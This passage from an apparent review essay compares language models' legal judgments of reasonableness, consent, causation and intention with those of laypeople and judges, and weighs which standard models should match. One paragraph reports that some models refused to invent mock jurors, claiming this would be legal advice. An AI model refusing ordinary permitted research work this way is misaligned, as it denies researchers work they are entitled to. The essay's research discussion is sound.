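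Patel and colleagues conclude that models track human judgments fairly well. Many of the medians are indeed close, but on 19 of the 25 questions the models' answers tended to be significantly higher or lower than people's. Some of the larger gaps concern what the government or a company may do:

| Reasonable amount | Median, people | Median, models |
|---|---|---|
| Police traffic stop (minutes) | 12 | 15 |
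| Wait before a criminal trial (weeks) | 6 | 12 |
| Detention of an immigrant before removal (days) | 10 | 90 |
| Carmaker's profits spent on extra safety (%) | 15 | 5 |
| Ban on working for a competitor (months) | 6 | 12 |

The researchers write that no mean or median from the models was "wildly divergent" from the human one. That is hard to reconcile with 90 days of detention for the models and 10 for people. A randomly chosen model answer would give a longer detention than a randomly chosen human answer about 94% of the time.

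They also suggest, as a preliminary finding, that models lean towards the government and corporations. But some answers lean the other way. Compared with people, models tended to set a lower price for a city permit to hold a demonstration and to tolerate fewer data breaches at a technology company.

A simpler explanation for some of the numbers is that the models are repeating the law. Federal immigration law generally gives the government 90 days to remove someone after a final removal order, and California law presumes that 24 hours is reasonable notice from a landlord. Nearly all the models' answers about a landlord's notice were 24 hours. Patel and colleagues think it unlikely that the answers to their questions were in the training data, but the law supplies a number for these two. A model that repeats that number is answering more like a lawyer than a layperson, although the prompt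 asked for a legal judgment.

Models also agreed with one another much more than people did. The spread of answers differed significantly on 20 questions, and people's answers usually varied more. On the price of a permit, at least half of the models' answers were exactly $50, while the typical person's answer was $75 away from the human median. Patel and colleagues say the models treat a standard, which calls for judgment, like a fixed rule. So even where the medians match, a survey of models would be a poor guide to how much jurors might disagree.

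The models' answers resembled those of men, white people, older people and graduates slightly more than those of other participants, by at most a quarter of a standard deviation. The significance tests for these differences used thousands of simulated combinations of answers, so they provide little evidence about whether the pattern would hold in a new sample of people. When the researchers compared the human groups on each of the 25 questions, they found significant differences on only three.

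### Could models be repeating published findings?

The human studies that Arbel repeated were published several years before the models he tested, so their text, or summaries of it, may well be in the training data. He argues that measuring differences between versions avoids this problem, because a model can't predict which detail he will vary and has no access to the ratings from other sessions. But the original articles describe both the details that varied and the results, so a model trained on them could reproduce the published differences even across separate sessions.

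Simple recall does not explain all of Arbel's results well. A model repeating Jaeger's conclusions would have given no weight to cost, and one repeating Sommers's ratings would have rated consent after the material lie above the midpoint. But recall could still explain the direction of an effect, which is what Arbel scores, without explaining its size. He acknowledges that he cannot rule out this kind of leakage.

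New questions offer a better test. In the study by Patel and colleagues, models' answers tended to be higher or lower than people's on 8 of Tobia's 13 published questions and on 11 of the 12 new ones. We would expect this difference if published material helped the models, but with so few questions it could easily be chance, and the new questions also cover different subjects. A stronger test would be to write new vignettes paired with the old ones, survey people after the models' training had ended, and check whether the models did equally well on both.

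### Would a different model or prompt give a different answer?

In Arbel's negligence study, Mistral Medium came closest to people on both effects together. In the consent study, Grok-4-Fast was closest with personas and GPT-5 Chat was closest with the default prompt. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 Chat each reproduced the consent finding with one kind of prompt but not the other. The best model in one study may therefore not do well in another.

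The agreement of seven out of eight models is also weaker evidence than it looks. Arbel calculates that this would happen by chance only 3.5% of the time, but the calculation assumes the models are independent. Companies train their models on overlapping text and in similar ways, so a quirk in one is likely to appear in others.

In *Generative Misinterpretation* (Harvard Journal on Legislation), Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein (2026) make a broader criticism of using models to interpret contracts and statutes. Their targets include an earlier article by Arbel and David Hoffman. They argue that these methods have a reliability gap, because small changes to a prompt or system can reverse the answer. They compare using these methods to surveying one consumer with questions the interviewer made up on the spot.

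Arbel's reasonable-person study does better because it runs many sessions, which averages out the random variation between a model's answers, and because he publishes his code and data. But averaging doesn't remove the influence of the wording, which is the same in every session. Comparing personas with the default prompt is a useful start, since using personas changed the cost effect by more than 2 points. Rewording the vignettes and rating questions would show how much the results depend on their wording.

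Grimmelman and colleagues also describe an epistemic gap, which concerns validity, or whether a method measures what it is supposed to. A careful survey of breakfast-cereal buyers could reliably establish how hot they think the sun is, but it would be a poor way to measure the sun's temperature. Similarly, a model might give consistent ratings that don't match the judgments of the people whose concept a researcher wants to study.

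Arbel can address the differences between models and laypeople where he has human answers to compare, but this is harder for a new question that nobody has put to people. In his three studies, the models exaggerated the effect of custom, rated consent after a lie lower than laypeople did, and came close to laypeople on what a court would do. No single correction would work for all three, and a researcher could not have predicted the low consent ratings from the negligence results.

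### Simulated jurors

*Michael Scott Is Not a Juror* (Harrington and Stillwell, 2026) used a different task to test whether models' ratings are as high or low as people's. Hundreds of mock jurors read about criminal cases and rated how incriminating a piece of evidence was, from 0 to 10. The researchers then gave GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 the jurors' demographic profiles and asked the models to rate the same evidence.

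GPT-4.1 was off by 2.52 points on average, Gemini by 2.93 and Claude by 3.36. Individual people's ratings differed from the group average by 2.03 points, so someone who ignored the profiles and always gave the average human rating would have done better than any of the models. Claude rated the evidence 2.34 points too low on average, while Gemini rated it 0.81 points too high.

Harrington and Stillwell got worse results when they first asked models to invent their own jurors. Some models refused on the ground that this would be legal advice. One produced a 102-year-old who worked part-time as a marine biologist and part-time as a DJ. Another produced Michael Scott, the paper-company manager from Scranton, Pennsylvania, who is the main character of the television comedy *The Office*. Using real profiles solved that problem, but some models were still less accurate for jurors with low incomes,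 less education or an ethnic-minority background.

These ratings concern the strength of evidence, so they bear only indirectly on consent and reasonableness. They do suggest that a demographic profile is not enough to make a model answer like the person it describes. Harrington and Stillwell had more success training an openly available model further on their mock jurors' answers, which made it considerably more accurate. That approach still requires surveying people first, and it would save effort only if the retrained model could also predict people's answers to cases unlike those in its training data.

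## How do language models judge causation, intention and rule-breaking?

The broadest comparison of models with people on these concepts is now old. Almeida, Nunes and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the psychology of LLMs' Moral and Legal Reasoning*, repeated eight human studies on GPT-4, Claude 2.1, Gemini Pro and Llama 2, which newer models have long since replaced. The eight covered:

- intention, using Knobe's story about the chairman
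- when deception is permissible
- moral values, using a standard questionnaire
- how people apply rules
- hindsight, using two of Kneer and Skoczeń's strawberry-farm experiments (counted as two studies)
- consent, using an experiment by Demaree-Cotton and Sommers
- causation, using the experiment on rule-breaking by Icard and colleagues

Each model answered 100 times per study, or 200 times for consent, but many answers were unusable. In one hindsight study, Gemini Pro gave only 28 valid responses.

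### Larger effects and less variation

GPT-4, Claude 2.1 and Gemini Pro always said that the chairman in Knobe's story harmed the environment intentionally and never said that he helped it intentionally. Among Knobe's participants, 82% said that he harmed it intentionally and 23% said that he helped it intentionally. Llama 2 also judged harming and helping differently, but the difference was smaller.

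Almeida and colleagues conclude from the eight studies that models tended to exaggerate the effects found in people, and that models' answers usually varied less than people's. Less variation can make an effect look exaggerated when researchers measure it in standard deviations. Suppose people rate someone's negligence at 3.5 out of 7 when nothing goes wrong and 4.5 when someone gets hurt, with a standard deviation of 2 in each group. The effect is (4.5 − 3.5)/2, or 0.5 standard deviations. If a model has the same two means but a standard deviation of 0.5, its effect is (4.5 − 3.5)/0.5, or 2. The model's effect looks four times as large, even though the injury raises both sets of ratings by one point.

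The smaller spread of the models' ratings explains only part of the exaggeration. In the strawberry-farm experiment where people estimated the risk before learning the outcome, the largest gap between the two endings was 0.83 standard deviations. For GPT-4, Claude 2.1 and Llama 2, the gaps ranged from 1.43 to 5.97. The average standard deviation was 0.88 for models and 1.62 for people, so the same difference in points would be a gap of 0.83 for people and about 1.5 for models. The flood therefore probably also moved the models' ratings by more points than it moved people's.

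The models gave uniform answers about the chairman even though the researchers set the "temperature", which controls the randomness in a model's choice of words, fairly high. At those settings, a model that gave "yes" a probability of only 60% would often have answered "no". The models must therefore have given nearly all their probability to one answer, on a question that divided people.

The models differed more when they saw both endings of the farm story. GPT-4 and Gemini Pro then rated the two owners similarly on probability and state of mind, much as people did, though GPT-4 still assigned more blame and punishment after the flood. Claude 2.1 still judged the owners' states of mind very differently, and most of Llama 2's gaps between the two owners grew. If a side-by-side comparison reveals which influences on judgment are mistakes, the results differ for each model.

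### High correlations can hide a different pattern

Almeida and colleagues also correlated each model's average rating for each version of a case with people's average rating. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two sets of averages rose and fell exactly together.

| Study | GPT-4 | Claude 2.1 | Gemini Pro | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applying rules | 0.92 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| Hindsight, one ending | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.44 | 0.71 |
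| Hindsight, both endings | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.82 |
| Consent | 0.58 | Excluded | 0.13 | 0.39 |
| Causation | 0.68 | −0.01 | 0.24 | 0.40 |

In the study of rules, people and language models judged whether someone had broken a rule by violating its wording, its purpose or both. The human participants, students on an introductory law course in Ireland, gave a rule's purpose much more weight when the purpose was morally good. Violating a good purpose raised their ratings by 2.02 points, compared with 0.35 for a bad one. All four models also gave more weight to good purposes, and here their answers varied almost as much as people's.

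The models agreed less with people about consent. Participants rated the consent of someone who could have thought carefully but didn't at 6.38 out of 7, slightly above the 5.98 for someone who had thought carefully. They rated the consent of someone unable to think carefully at 4.78. All three models in the analysis rated the careless person's consent below the careful person's, which is closer to the theorists' view of valid consent than the participants' ratings were.

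The models' overall consent ratings also differed. GPT-4's mean was 6.18, above people's 5.70, while Gemini Pro's was about 4.2 and Llama 2's was 2.22. So not every model trained to be a careful assistant gives the low consent ratings reported in *The Generative Reasonable Person*.

The causation study tested whether models share a pattern that Icard and colleagues found in people. When an outcome needed two people's actions, all four models, like people, gave higher causal ratings to a person who had broken a rule, although Claude 2.1's difference could have been chance. When either action alone was enough, GPT-4 and Gemini Pro still rated the rule-breaker higher, by 1.2 and 0.71 standard deviations. Claude 2.1 and Llama 2 rated the rule-breaker lower, as people do, but the confidence intervals for both differences included zero.

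GPT-4's answers on causation had the highest correlation with people's, but they reversed the most distinctive human result. They fit Alicke's blame-based explanation better than people's answers do. The researchers told the models to reply with a number and no explanation, so GPT-4 could not first write out what would have happened without the rule-breaker. Many current models reason before they answer and might do better.

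In *MoCa*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested more stories and found only modest agreement. They collected 144 stories about causation and 62 moral dilemmas from published papers, and asked 25 people a yes-or-no question about each. They counted a story as ambiguous if between 40% and 60% of people said "yes". GPT-4, the best model, matched people's category ("yes", "no" or "ambiguous") for 43% of the causal stories and 42% of the dilemmas. Always answering "no" would have matched 35% of the causal stories, and always answering "ambiguous" would have matched 47% of the dilemmas.

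This is a harsh measure, because with only 25 people per story, one or two different answers could change the category. The analysis of what influenced each model is more informative. People were more likely to call something a cause if it broke a rule than if it was merely unusual. GPT-4 and an early Claude model showed the same tendency, but ChatGPT showed the opposite. People also found harm more acceptable as a side effect than as a means to an end, but no model's answers clearly showed this pattern. Giving a model different personas hardly changed its agreement with people on causation, which ranged from 37% with the worst persona to 43% with the best.

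### Do newer models understand what a rule is for?

The best evidence about newer models concerns rule-breaking. In *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models*, Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan (2026) ran five experiments on 13 models, with GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 among the newest. In one story, a restaurant bans dogs so that unruly pets won't disturb customers. A blind man who brings a well-trained guide dog breaks the text of the rule but not its purpose, while a man who brings an unruly monkey does the opposite.

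In the first experiment, 115 people and four models (GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini Pro and Llama 3.2) rated how strongly they agreed that the person in each story had broken the rule. Half read published stories. The rest read matching stories that the researchers wrote after the models' training data ended, so the models could not have memorized people's answers to them.

The rule's text and its purpose both affected every model's ratings, in the old stories and the new. Violating the text raised people's ratings by 3.08 points on the 7-point scale in the old stories and by 2.78 in the new ones. The researchers had not expected the effect to be smaller in the new stories, but all four models showed a drop too. The difference in people was small and only just significant (p = .036), so it needs replicating. A model that was only reproducing published results could not have matched it, however.

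A second experiment used four smaller, newer models: GPT-5 Mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen 3. The researchers varied the instructions and reversed the rating scale, so that 1 meant "strongly agree". Correlations with people's average ratings were about 0.78 or higher, with a median of 0.91. This is good evidence that the models responded to the content of the stories and did not just favour certain numbers.

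Models can respond to both a rule's text and its purpose yet disagree about cases where the two conflict. In a later experiment that told models to reflect for 15 seconds, Claude 3 classified violations of only the text as rule-breaking 98% of the time, compared with 70% for Gemini Pro. For violations of only the purpose, the rates were 24% for Claude 3 and 49% for Gemini Pro. Gemini Pro might therefore classify the blind man with his guide dog as not breaking the rule, while Claude 3 would almost certainly classify him as breaking it.

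That experiment drew on a finding that people rely more on a rule's purpose when they have only four seconds to answer, and more on its text when they have to wait 15 seconds. Telling a model that it has four seconds does not change how much computing it does before it answers. The instruction had no effect on GPT-4o and Llama 3.2, while Claude 3 and Gemini Pro partly followed the human pattern. Among the smaller models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash shifted in the same direction as people, but GPT-5 Mini and Qwen 3 gave purpose more weight after the supposed delay.

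Nunes and colleagues suggest that a model that ignores the time limit may be applying the concept competently, and that one whose answers change under the limit as people's do may have memorized people's answers. But some of the prompts told the model that it was a participant in a study, so a model might change its answers because it was playing a hurried participant, without having memorized anything.

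The last experiment varied how much five models could reason. Most showed no detectable change. For Claude Sonnet 5, more reasoning slightly reduced the influence of the text, and the open model GPT-OSS also changed its answers somewhat. In the first two experiments, the models' answers varied less than people's, even though the researchers had chosen each model's settings to match the spread of human answers as closely as possible. In the first experiment, the average standard deviation was 1.16 for people and between 0.57 and 0.70 for the models.

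### Intention, knowledge and hindsight in newer models

Recent evidence about intention is much scarcer. In *Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability*, Raimondi, Dalbagno and Gabbrielli (2025) tested small open models on 80 stories like the one about the chairman. In one, a man releases a gadget to meet a deadline, knowing it will kill babies and not caring. They compared each model before and after fine-tuning, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The table gives the difference between the average intention ratings, on a scale from 0 to 10, for harmful and helpful side effects.

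| Model | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) | 0.24 | 1.60 |
| Mistral (7 billion) | 0.06 | 1.67 |
| Gemma 2 (9 billion) | 0.51 | 3.83 |
| Gemma 2 (27 billion) | 0.39 | 6.07 |

In an earlier study, 22 people who rated 20 of the stories had a gap of 3.15. Llama and Mistral had smaller gaps partly because they also tended to call helpful side effects intentional, rating them about 6.5 on average, compared with people's 4.5.

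Raimondi and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning introduces the bias. In three of the models, they almost eliminated the gap by replacing the internal activity at a single layer with activity from the same model before fine-tuning. Another explanation is that the original models were not answering the question, since a model trained only to continue text may give middling ratings whatever the story says. Fine-tuning would then have taught the models to use the scale, and replacing the layer would have partly undone this. Including plainly deliberate and plainly accidental acts would help decide between the explanations. If the original models rated those acts differently but still treated harmful and helpful side effects alike, the researchers' conclusion would be much stronger.

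No published study appears to have tested whether current models distinguish the Model Penal Code's four mental states, or whether the early hindsight results still hold. The closest evidence on knowledge is *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026), which compares models with people on a story about allocating health care. The story varied whether a patient had certain information, had access to it or had no access. People's average answers differed by at most 0.61 points out of 7 across these versions, while the models' answers differed much more. Models also assigned less fault overall. A model whose judgments depend more than laypeople's on what someone knew might separate knowing from reckless harm better than the participants who sorted the stories about John. This is a guess, because the health-care story did not involve a crime and the questions did not cover different degrees of risk.

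Recent work on causation mostly tests how models judge likelihood, not how they choose which of several necessary conditions counts as the cause. *Do Large Language Models Reason Causally Like Us?* (Dettki, Lake and colleagues, 2025) compares people with four models on problems in which two independent causes can produce the same effect. For example, if a lawn is wet and we learn that the sprinkler was on, rain becomes a less likely explanation. GPT-4o and Claude drew this kind of inference, but Gemini Pro and GPT-3.5 did not. *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* (2026) extends the comparison to more than 20 models. A model could do well on these problems and still depart from ordinary judgment about which condition counts as the cause.

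### A war-crimes appeal before judges, students and GPT-4o

Short vignettes leave out most of what a judge reads. *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2026) used much longer materials, taken from an experiment that Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn ran with 31 US federal judges and later with 91 law students. Participants decided an appeal by a military commander convicted of aiding war crimes in the former Yugoslavia. The legal issue was whether a conviction required that he had "specifically directed" his help towards the crimes.

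Participants in the experiment received an earlier decision that supported either upholding or reversing the conviction. The experiment also varied the defendant, who either regretted the violence and later worked for reconciliation, or showed no remorse and mocked the tribunal. His attitude after the war was irrelevant to the legal issue.

GPT-4o decided the appeal 100 times, 25 for each combination. The table shows how each feature changed the rate of upholding the conviction, according to the simplest of Posner and Saran's statistical models.

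| Who decided | Precedent favoured reversal | Defendant was unsympathetic |
|---|---|---|
| Federal judges | +15 points (not significant) | +35 points |
| Law students | −32 points | +1 point |
| GPT-4o | −22 points | −6 points (not significant) |

Like the students, GPT-4o followed precedent and largely ignored the defendant's character, while the judges did the reverse. The difference was clearest when precedent favoured upholding the sympathetic man's conviction. GPT-4o upheld it every time and the students 91% of the time, but the judges only 40% of the time. The judges' figure is very imprecise because there were 31 judges split across four groups.

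GPT-4o's explanations were less like the students' than its decisions were. It mentioned precedent in 99% of its explanations and never mentioned policy, which 63% of the students and 16% of the judges discussed. None of the judges mentioned sympathy, so a model that learned from judges' written opinions would not learn how much sympathy affects them. Posner and Saran suggest that GPT-4o learned this official account of judging. It still did not consider sympathy when told that real judges often do, or when told to decide as a legal realist, someone who takes account of more than the formal rules.

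Posner and Saran then ran the experiment on newer models, including Gemini 3 Pro, at different temperatures. In 12 of the 14 runs, the model's decisions were closer to the students' than to the judges'. Both exceptions were runs of GPT-4.1. Gemini 3 Pro still differed widely from the students, with rates of upholding the conviction that were an average of 33 percentage points away from theirs, compared with 11 for GPT-4o in the original test.

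Some newer models also responded to sympathy. Posner and Saran think GPT-4o may have missed the relevant details because it received summaries of the longest documents. That seems unlikely, because the details were in the statement of facts and the briefs, which it received in full.

Following precedent may not make someone a better judge. Posner and Saran argue that if GPT-4o decides like a student, it is probably a worse judge than a professional, unless students are better judges than professionals. However, students could be better at ignoring an irrelevant feature of one case and still be worse at the rest of judging. The precedents were also persuasive, not binding, so a judge who declined to follow one did not necessarily make a legal error.

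The experiment complicates the question of whether models answer like laypeople or like lawyers. It had no lay participants, and its two groups of legally trained people disagreed with each other, so a model cannot match "lawyers" in general. The fine-print studies also showed that sticking to the written rule is not a sure sign of legal training. The experiment does provide evidence that models give legal authority considerable weight when they are given it. The vignettes about causes and intentions supplied no such authority, and morality and outcomes often influenced the models' answers to them, as they do laypeople's.

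In *Silicon Formalism* (2026), Posner and Saran found a similar result in a more ordinary case, a car accident in which the judge had to choose which state's law governed damages. Neither the law nor sympathy had influenced 61 human judges. Most models followed the law and ignored sympathy. GPT-4.1 was again an exception, as the legal rule shifted its decisions in the wrong direction.

Other irrelevant features do influence models. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) reports that ChatGPT and DeepSeek V3.1 gave dollar figures 1.6 to 2.1 times as high when the company in a case was prestigious, while people gave figures three times as high. An expert witness's university changed the models' ratings of how likely a death sentence was by at most 0.6 points out of 10, compared with 1.5 for people. In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), researchers steered models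 towards anger before they judged cases such as drunk driving and medical error. Models that reasoned before answering tended to assign more blame and punishment, as angry people do. Without the reasoning step, the effect shrank, disappeared or reversed in some of them.

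## Which standard should a model's concepts match?

Sommers surveyed people about Marvin, who agrees to ankle surgery because his doctor lies about his insurance. Two-thirds leaned towards saying that he consented, but on the canonical view he did not. Survey results can't determine which answer is right, so anyone who trains or tests a language model on such cases has to decide which to count as correct.

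The model's concept of consent could match:

- what most laypeople think
- written doctrine, as it stands in statutes, judgments and treatises
- how judges, lawyers or other experts apply the word
- a reasoned ideal, which may correct all of these
- no single standard, with the model keeping the concepts apart and telling the user which one it is using

Legal scholars have long argued about which of the first four standards the law should follow. Only some of their arguments apply to models.

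### The case for the lay majority

Robinson and Darley want criminal law to stay close to lay opinion so that people remain willing to obey it. As Sommers reports, they think public opinion should be "an influential factor" for the people who draft the rules, but they do not want it to dictate them. Joshua Kleinfeld takes a similar view and adds the democratic argument that members of a community govern themselves only if they can see their own norms in its law.

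Fair notice is another reason. In *State v. Ramsey* (1989), Ramsey asked a truck driver for a lift to a party, and the driver agreed. Ramsey had made up the party to lure him to a remote place, attack him and steal his car. Under Iowa's kidnapping statute, prosecutors had to show that Ramsey had removed the driver without his consent. Ramsey argued that the driver had consented, since the statute did not mention deception. The Iowa Supreme Court disagreed and held that force and "artful deception" had the same result. Sommers has little sympathy for Ramsey, who knew he was breaking the law, but she thinks a layperson would not see this as the same offence as kidnapping by force. Someone who read the statute with the ordinary concept of consent in mind would misjudge what it prohibits.

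Juries bring lay concepts into the law whether or not legislators want them to. According to Sommers, 21 states do not define consent in their criminal codes, and eight of those states punish sexual penetration "without consent".

The argument from public opinion works only if people broadly agree. In Sommers's studies, between an eighth and a half of participants rejected the majority view, depending on the case. Robinson replies that people need to agree only on how cases rank, not on the exact punishment for each. Sommers thinks judgments of consent would pass this test, because people see less consent after a threat than after most lies, and less after an essential lie than after other lies.

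That is agreement in direction, the same lenient test Arbel applied to models. It may be enough for a legislature that wants to know which of two offences to punish more. It can't settle whether Marvin consented, because two people can rank every case identically and still disagree about where in the ranking consent ends.

Obedience also gives little reason to build lay concepts into a model, since nobody has to obey a model. The argument from fair notice applies better to models. If Marvin asks a chatbot whether he consented and it replies only "no", he may not realize that it means something different by "consent" than he does.

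### The majority can be wrong

Few researchers in experimental jurisprudence think that law should generally reflect lay views, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Sommers objects that "community views can be wrong". Moral intuitions can be tribal, short-sighted and cruel, and she suspects that the ordinary concept of consent would not survive careful evaluation, because it disregards what matters to the particular person.

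Kneer and Bourgeois-Gironde object to the lay concept of intent for a different reason. They think it reflects a bias that the law should try to eliminate. Their evidence looks weaker now that the effect of severity has failed to appear in other stories, but their argument still raises a problem for anyone who wants a model to match "the lay concept". People often judge a case differently after comparing it with another. Their initial judgment is a better guide to what they will say about a single case, but the judgment they make after the comparison may be closer to what they would stand by on reflection. A developer has to choose which of these a model should match, because the data don't determine it.

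### Written law or the people who apply it?

Written doctrine has advantages over a survey because someone with authority adopted it and users can check a model's answers against it. But legal texts often have gaps or conflict with each other. Where a criminal code doesn't define consent, a model has no statutory definition to match. A model that relied on the old formula that consent induced by fraud is no consent at all would misstate the law of rape in most American states.

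Jiménez (2024) argues in *On Legal Expertise* that the law is more than the sum of its authoritative texts. In his view, legal experts can tell which norms are valid because they have absorbed the habits, commitments and values behind legal argument in their jurisdiction, and this expertise determines what the law is. For example, an experienced lawyer knows where judges apply the fraud formula and where they quietly ignore it, although no statute lists the exceptions. On this view, a model meant to state the law should match expert judgment, not just the texts.

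In *Some Doubts about Folk Jurisprudence*, Jiménez gives a related reason for excluding the general public, arguing that law is a system of government with its own artificial concepts and that the officials who run it make it what it is. The Encyclopedia reports Tobia's reply that, by this reasoning, legal philosophers have also been looking in the wrong place for decades, because they consult their own intuitions and most of them are not officials. This shows that the objection applies to more than surveys, but not that it is mistaken. Tobia's stronger reply is that laypeople help to make law when they sit on juries, and that every judge was once a layperson and probably still relies on some ordinary understanding.

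Flanagan (2023) argues in *The burning armchair* that the appeal to legal professionals is circular. We can recognize biologists by how well they predict nature, but someone is a judge only because a law made her one. To identify the judges, we must be able to tell a real source of law from a fake one, such as a made-up constitution. That already requires a concept of law, so we can't get the concept entirely from the judges.

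The argument is good against the claim that officials settle what law in general is, which is Flanagan's subject. It is much weaker against the claim that they settle what "consent" or "proximate cause" means, because once we know who the judges are, we can ask them what these terms mean without circularity. Flanagan also notes that Jiménez has moderated his claim in later work.

A more relevant reply, which the Encyclopedia also takes from Flanagan, is that judges and scholars often give weight to how ordinary people understand legal terms. If officials fix a term's meaning, they can do so by deferring to everyone else. Something like this happens with "reasonable". Güver and Kneer describe the law as outsourcing the word's meaning to ordinary people while limiting it through jury instructions, which vary greatly between states. Jiménez himself accepts that some legal concepts, including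 reasonableness, "invite or require the use of lay understandings". By contrast, the Model Penal Code defines "knowingly", which leaves much less for the public to decide. The right standard can therefore differ between concepts, even if officials have the last word.

In an abstract posted on The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, the law professors William Baude and Stephen Sachs argue that legal rules depend on what a community accepts and that this community "need not be limited to an official class".

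Someone who wants a model's concepts to match those of experts still has to choose which experts, because different fields can disagree. The Encyclopedia compares two surveys about legal positivism, roughly the view that a rule can be law whatever its moral merits. 40% of philosophers endorsed it, compared with 74% of American law professors.

### A reasoned ideal

Sommers thinks that anyone who rejects the majority's concept needs an independent theory of consent, and that survey data can't provide one. The theory may differ between areas of law. Whether police deception invalidates consent to a search depends partly on the purpose of the constitutional protection against searches, which has little to do with whether a misleading advertisement invalidates a sale.

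The main theories reach similar conclusions in Marvin's case. On the autonomy account, the lie undermined his consent. On Posner's economic argument, the law should put the burden on the doctor, because it is easier for the doctor not to lie than for every patient to guard against lies. This is also an answer to the participants who blamed Marvin for not phoning his insurer.

Of these standards, only an ideal can correct an unjust majority or an unjust court. But people disagree about what the ideal is. Agreement among specialists may not help much because, as Flanagan points out, philosophers could share intuitions because their teachers passed them on or because people with those intuitions are more likely to become philosophers. A company that trained its own theory of consent into a model would also apply it to users in many countries, whose legislatures may have chosen differently.

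That objection is serious if the theory leads a model to tell people they lack a right the law gives them, but much less serious if the theory only makes the model more careful about its own conduct than the law requires.

### Keeping the concepts apart

According to the Encyclopedia, Tobia sees a different use for surveys, which is to help distinguish an ordinary concept from the legal concept with the same name. This doesn't settle which of the two to use. A model built on this idea might tell Marvin that most people would say he consented, that a court might disagree, and that the difference could affect what he does next.

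Legislators can separate the concepts too. Sommers recommends that a legislature that wants a law to cover deception say so, instead of relying on the words "without consent". Iowa had done this elsewhere in its code. Its false imprisonment statute covers restricting someone's freedom to move by "force, threat, or deception", so a reader can understand it without a theory of consent.

This approach is the most informative of the five, but it postpones some decisions. A clinic has to decide whether to operate, and a list of definitions doesn't settle that. When a user doesn't specify a concept, one still has to come first in the answer. Telling models to answer as ordinary people moved them only part of the way towards lay judgments about hidden fees, so an answer labelled with the lay concept might not actually apply it. A developer would have to test the answers against human data for each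 concept, as well as check that the labels are there.

### The reasonable person as a target for AI safety

In *Position*, Rane (2024) argues that machine-learning researchers should make the reasonable person an explicit goal. Models imitate human behaviour, so Rane suggests looking at how we govern the people they imitate. Nobody can list in advance every reasonable action in every situation, so the law relies on a flexible standard that people understand well enough to avoid most disputes. Rane also wants researchers to study both the number and the kinds of mistakes a model makes. A reasonable mistake is one that a person could understand, work around and repair.

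This standard is appealing partly because it avoids questions about what a model "really" intends. In *Embry v. Hargadine, McKittrick Dry Goods Co.* (1907), an employee threatened to leave unless the firm renewed his contract. The president told him "go ahead, you're all right", and later said he had never meant to renew it. The court held the firm to what a reasonable person would have understood the president's words to mean. Rane compares this with a recent Canadian case, in which a tribunal held an airline liable for false information its chatbot had given to customers. The tribunal did not have to determine whether the chatbot had meant to mislead anyone.

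However, "reasonable" is still incomplete as a training target. Rane says that the reasonable person is not the average person, who may occasionally text while driving. That rules out the simplest account of reasonableness but leaves the economic, moral and hybrid ones. Two companies could each train a model to be reasonable, with one model following the Hand formula and the other following what careful people usually do. The models would then give different answers about whether the farm should have bought the hay-drying machine.

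The proposal is also more about conduct than concepts. A model could behave as a reasonable person would while using a lawyer's concept of consent, or use the lay concept and behave badly. But Rane does discuss one case that bears on the choice between concepts, *Raffles v. Wichelhaus* (1864). Two merchants agreed on a shipment of cotton from a ship called *Peerless*, but each had a different ship of that name in mind. The court did not enforce the contract because both readings were equally reasonable. Rane suggests that researchers could help models deal with this kind of ambiguity before it causes a misunderstanding. "Consent" is similarly ambiguous when a patient and a lawyer use it, and a model could ask which meaning is intended before acting on either.

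### A dictionary of lay judgments

Arbel's proposal in *The Generative Reasonable Person* leaves the choice of standard to judges. One of his examples is *Leonard v. PepsiCo* (1999), about a television advertisement that jokingly offered a fighter jet for Pepsi points. The judge ruled that no reasonable person would have taken it as a real offer. Arbel asks how a judge sitting alone is supposed to know what the teenagers in Pepsi's audience would have thought, though he does not say she was wrong.

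He wants courts to consult models as "a dictionary for reasonableness". A judge could still reject the lay view, but doing so would be "a choice to be justified, not a fact to be assumed". Consulting a model would also be cheap, whereas a full mock jury can cost $50,000 or more, which only wealthy litigants can afford.

Requiring judges to explain why they depart from lay opinion is a good idea whether or not models are involved. The weak point is the dictionary's accuracy. Models rated the consent of Steve, the customer who wanted travel points, much lower than people did. A judge who took the models' ratings as the lay view and explained why she disagreed would be rejecting an opinion that laypeople do not hold.

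Flanagan's discussion of real dictionaries suggests another limit. Lexicographers list the features that best help readers recognize something, and may leave out a feature that rarely makes a difference. Courts often have to decide the rare cases in which it does. Arbel's method handles such cases better than an ordinary dictionary because he can vary one feature at a time, but its answers are hardest to check in unusual cases that nobody has asked people about.

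Hacohen and Elkin-Koren (2026), in *Majoritarian Signals*, are more cautious. They propose letting courts use common patterns in a model's output as evidence about open-ended standards, such as reasonable care and ordinary meaning, but not as definitive answers, and with procedural safeguards. They accept that careless use could entrench historical bias.

Their own example shows how the same pattern can be both accurate and harmful. Earlier research on word statistics found that "nurse" and "librarian" were closer to female terms, and "engineer" and "carpenter" to male ones. These associations correlated with actual differences in employment (r = 0.50), which is a reason to use such patterns to describe society but not to think they are fair. A court that used them to decide what employers may reasonably expect of women would be treating a description as a rule.

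### Whose experience counts as reasonable?

Feminist legal scholars have made a similar objection to the reasonable person for decades. They argue that a standard can look neutral while encoding the experience of the dominant group. In *Ellison v. Brady* (1991), a federal appeals court accepted a version of this argument. It assessed a sexual harassment claim from the perspective of a reasonable woman because it thought a sex-blind standard tended to be biased towards men. Mayo Moran wrote in 2003 that the reasonable person often bears "a rather suspicious similarity to the judge", and she has proposed an egalitarian version of the standard.

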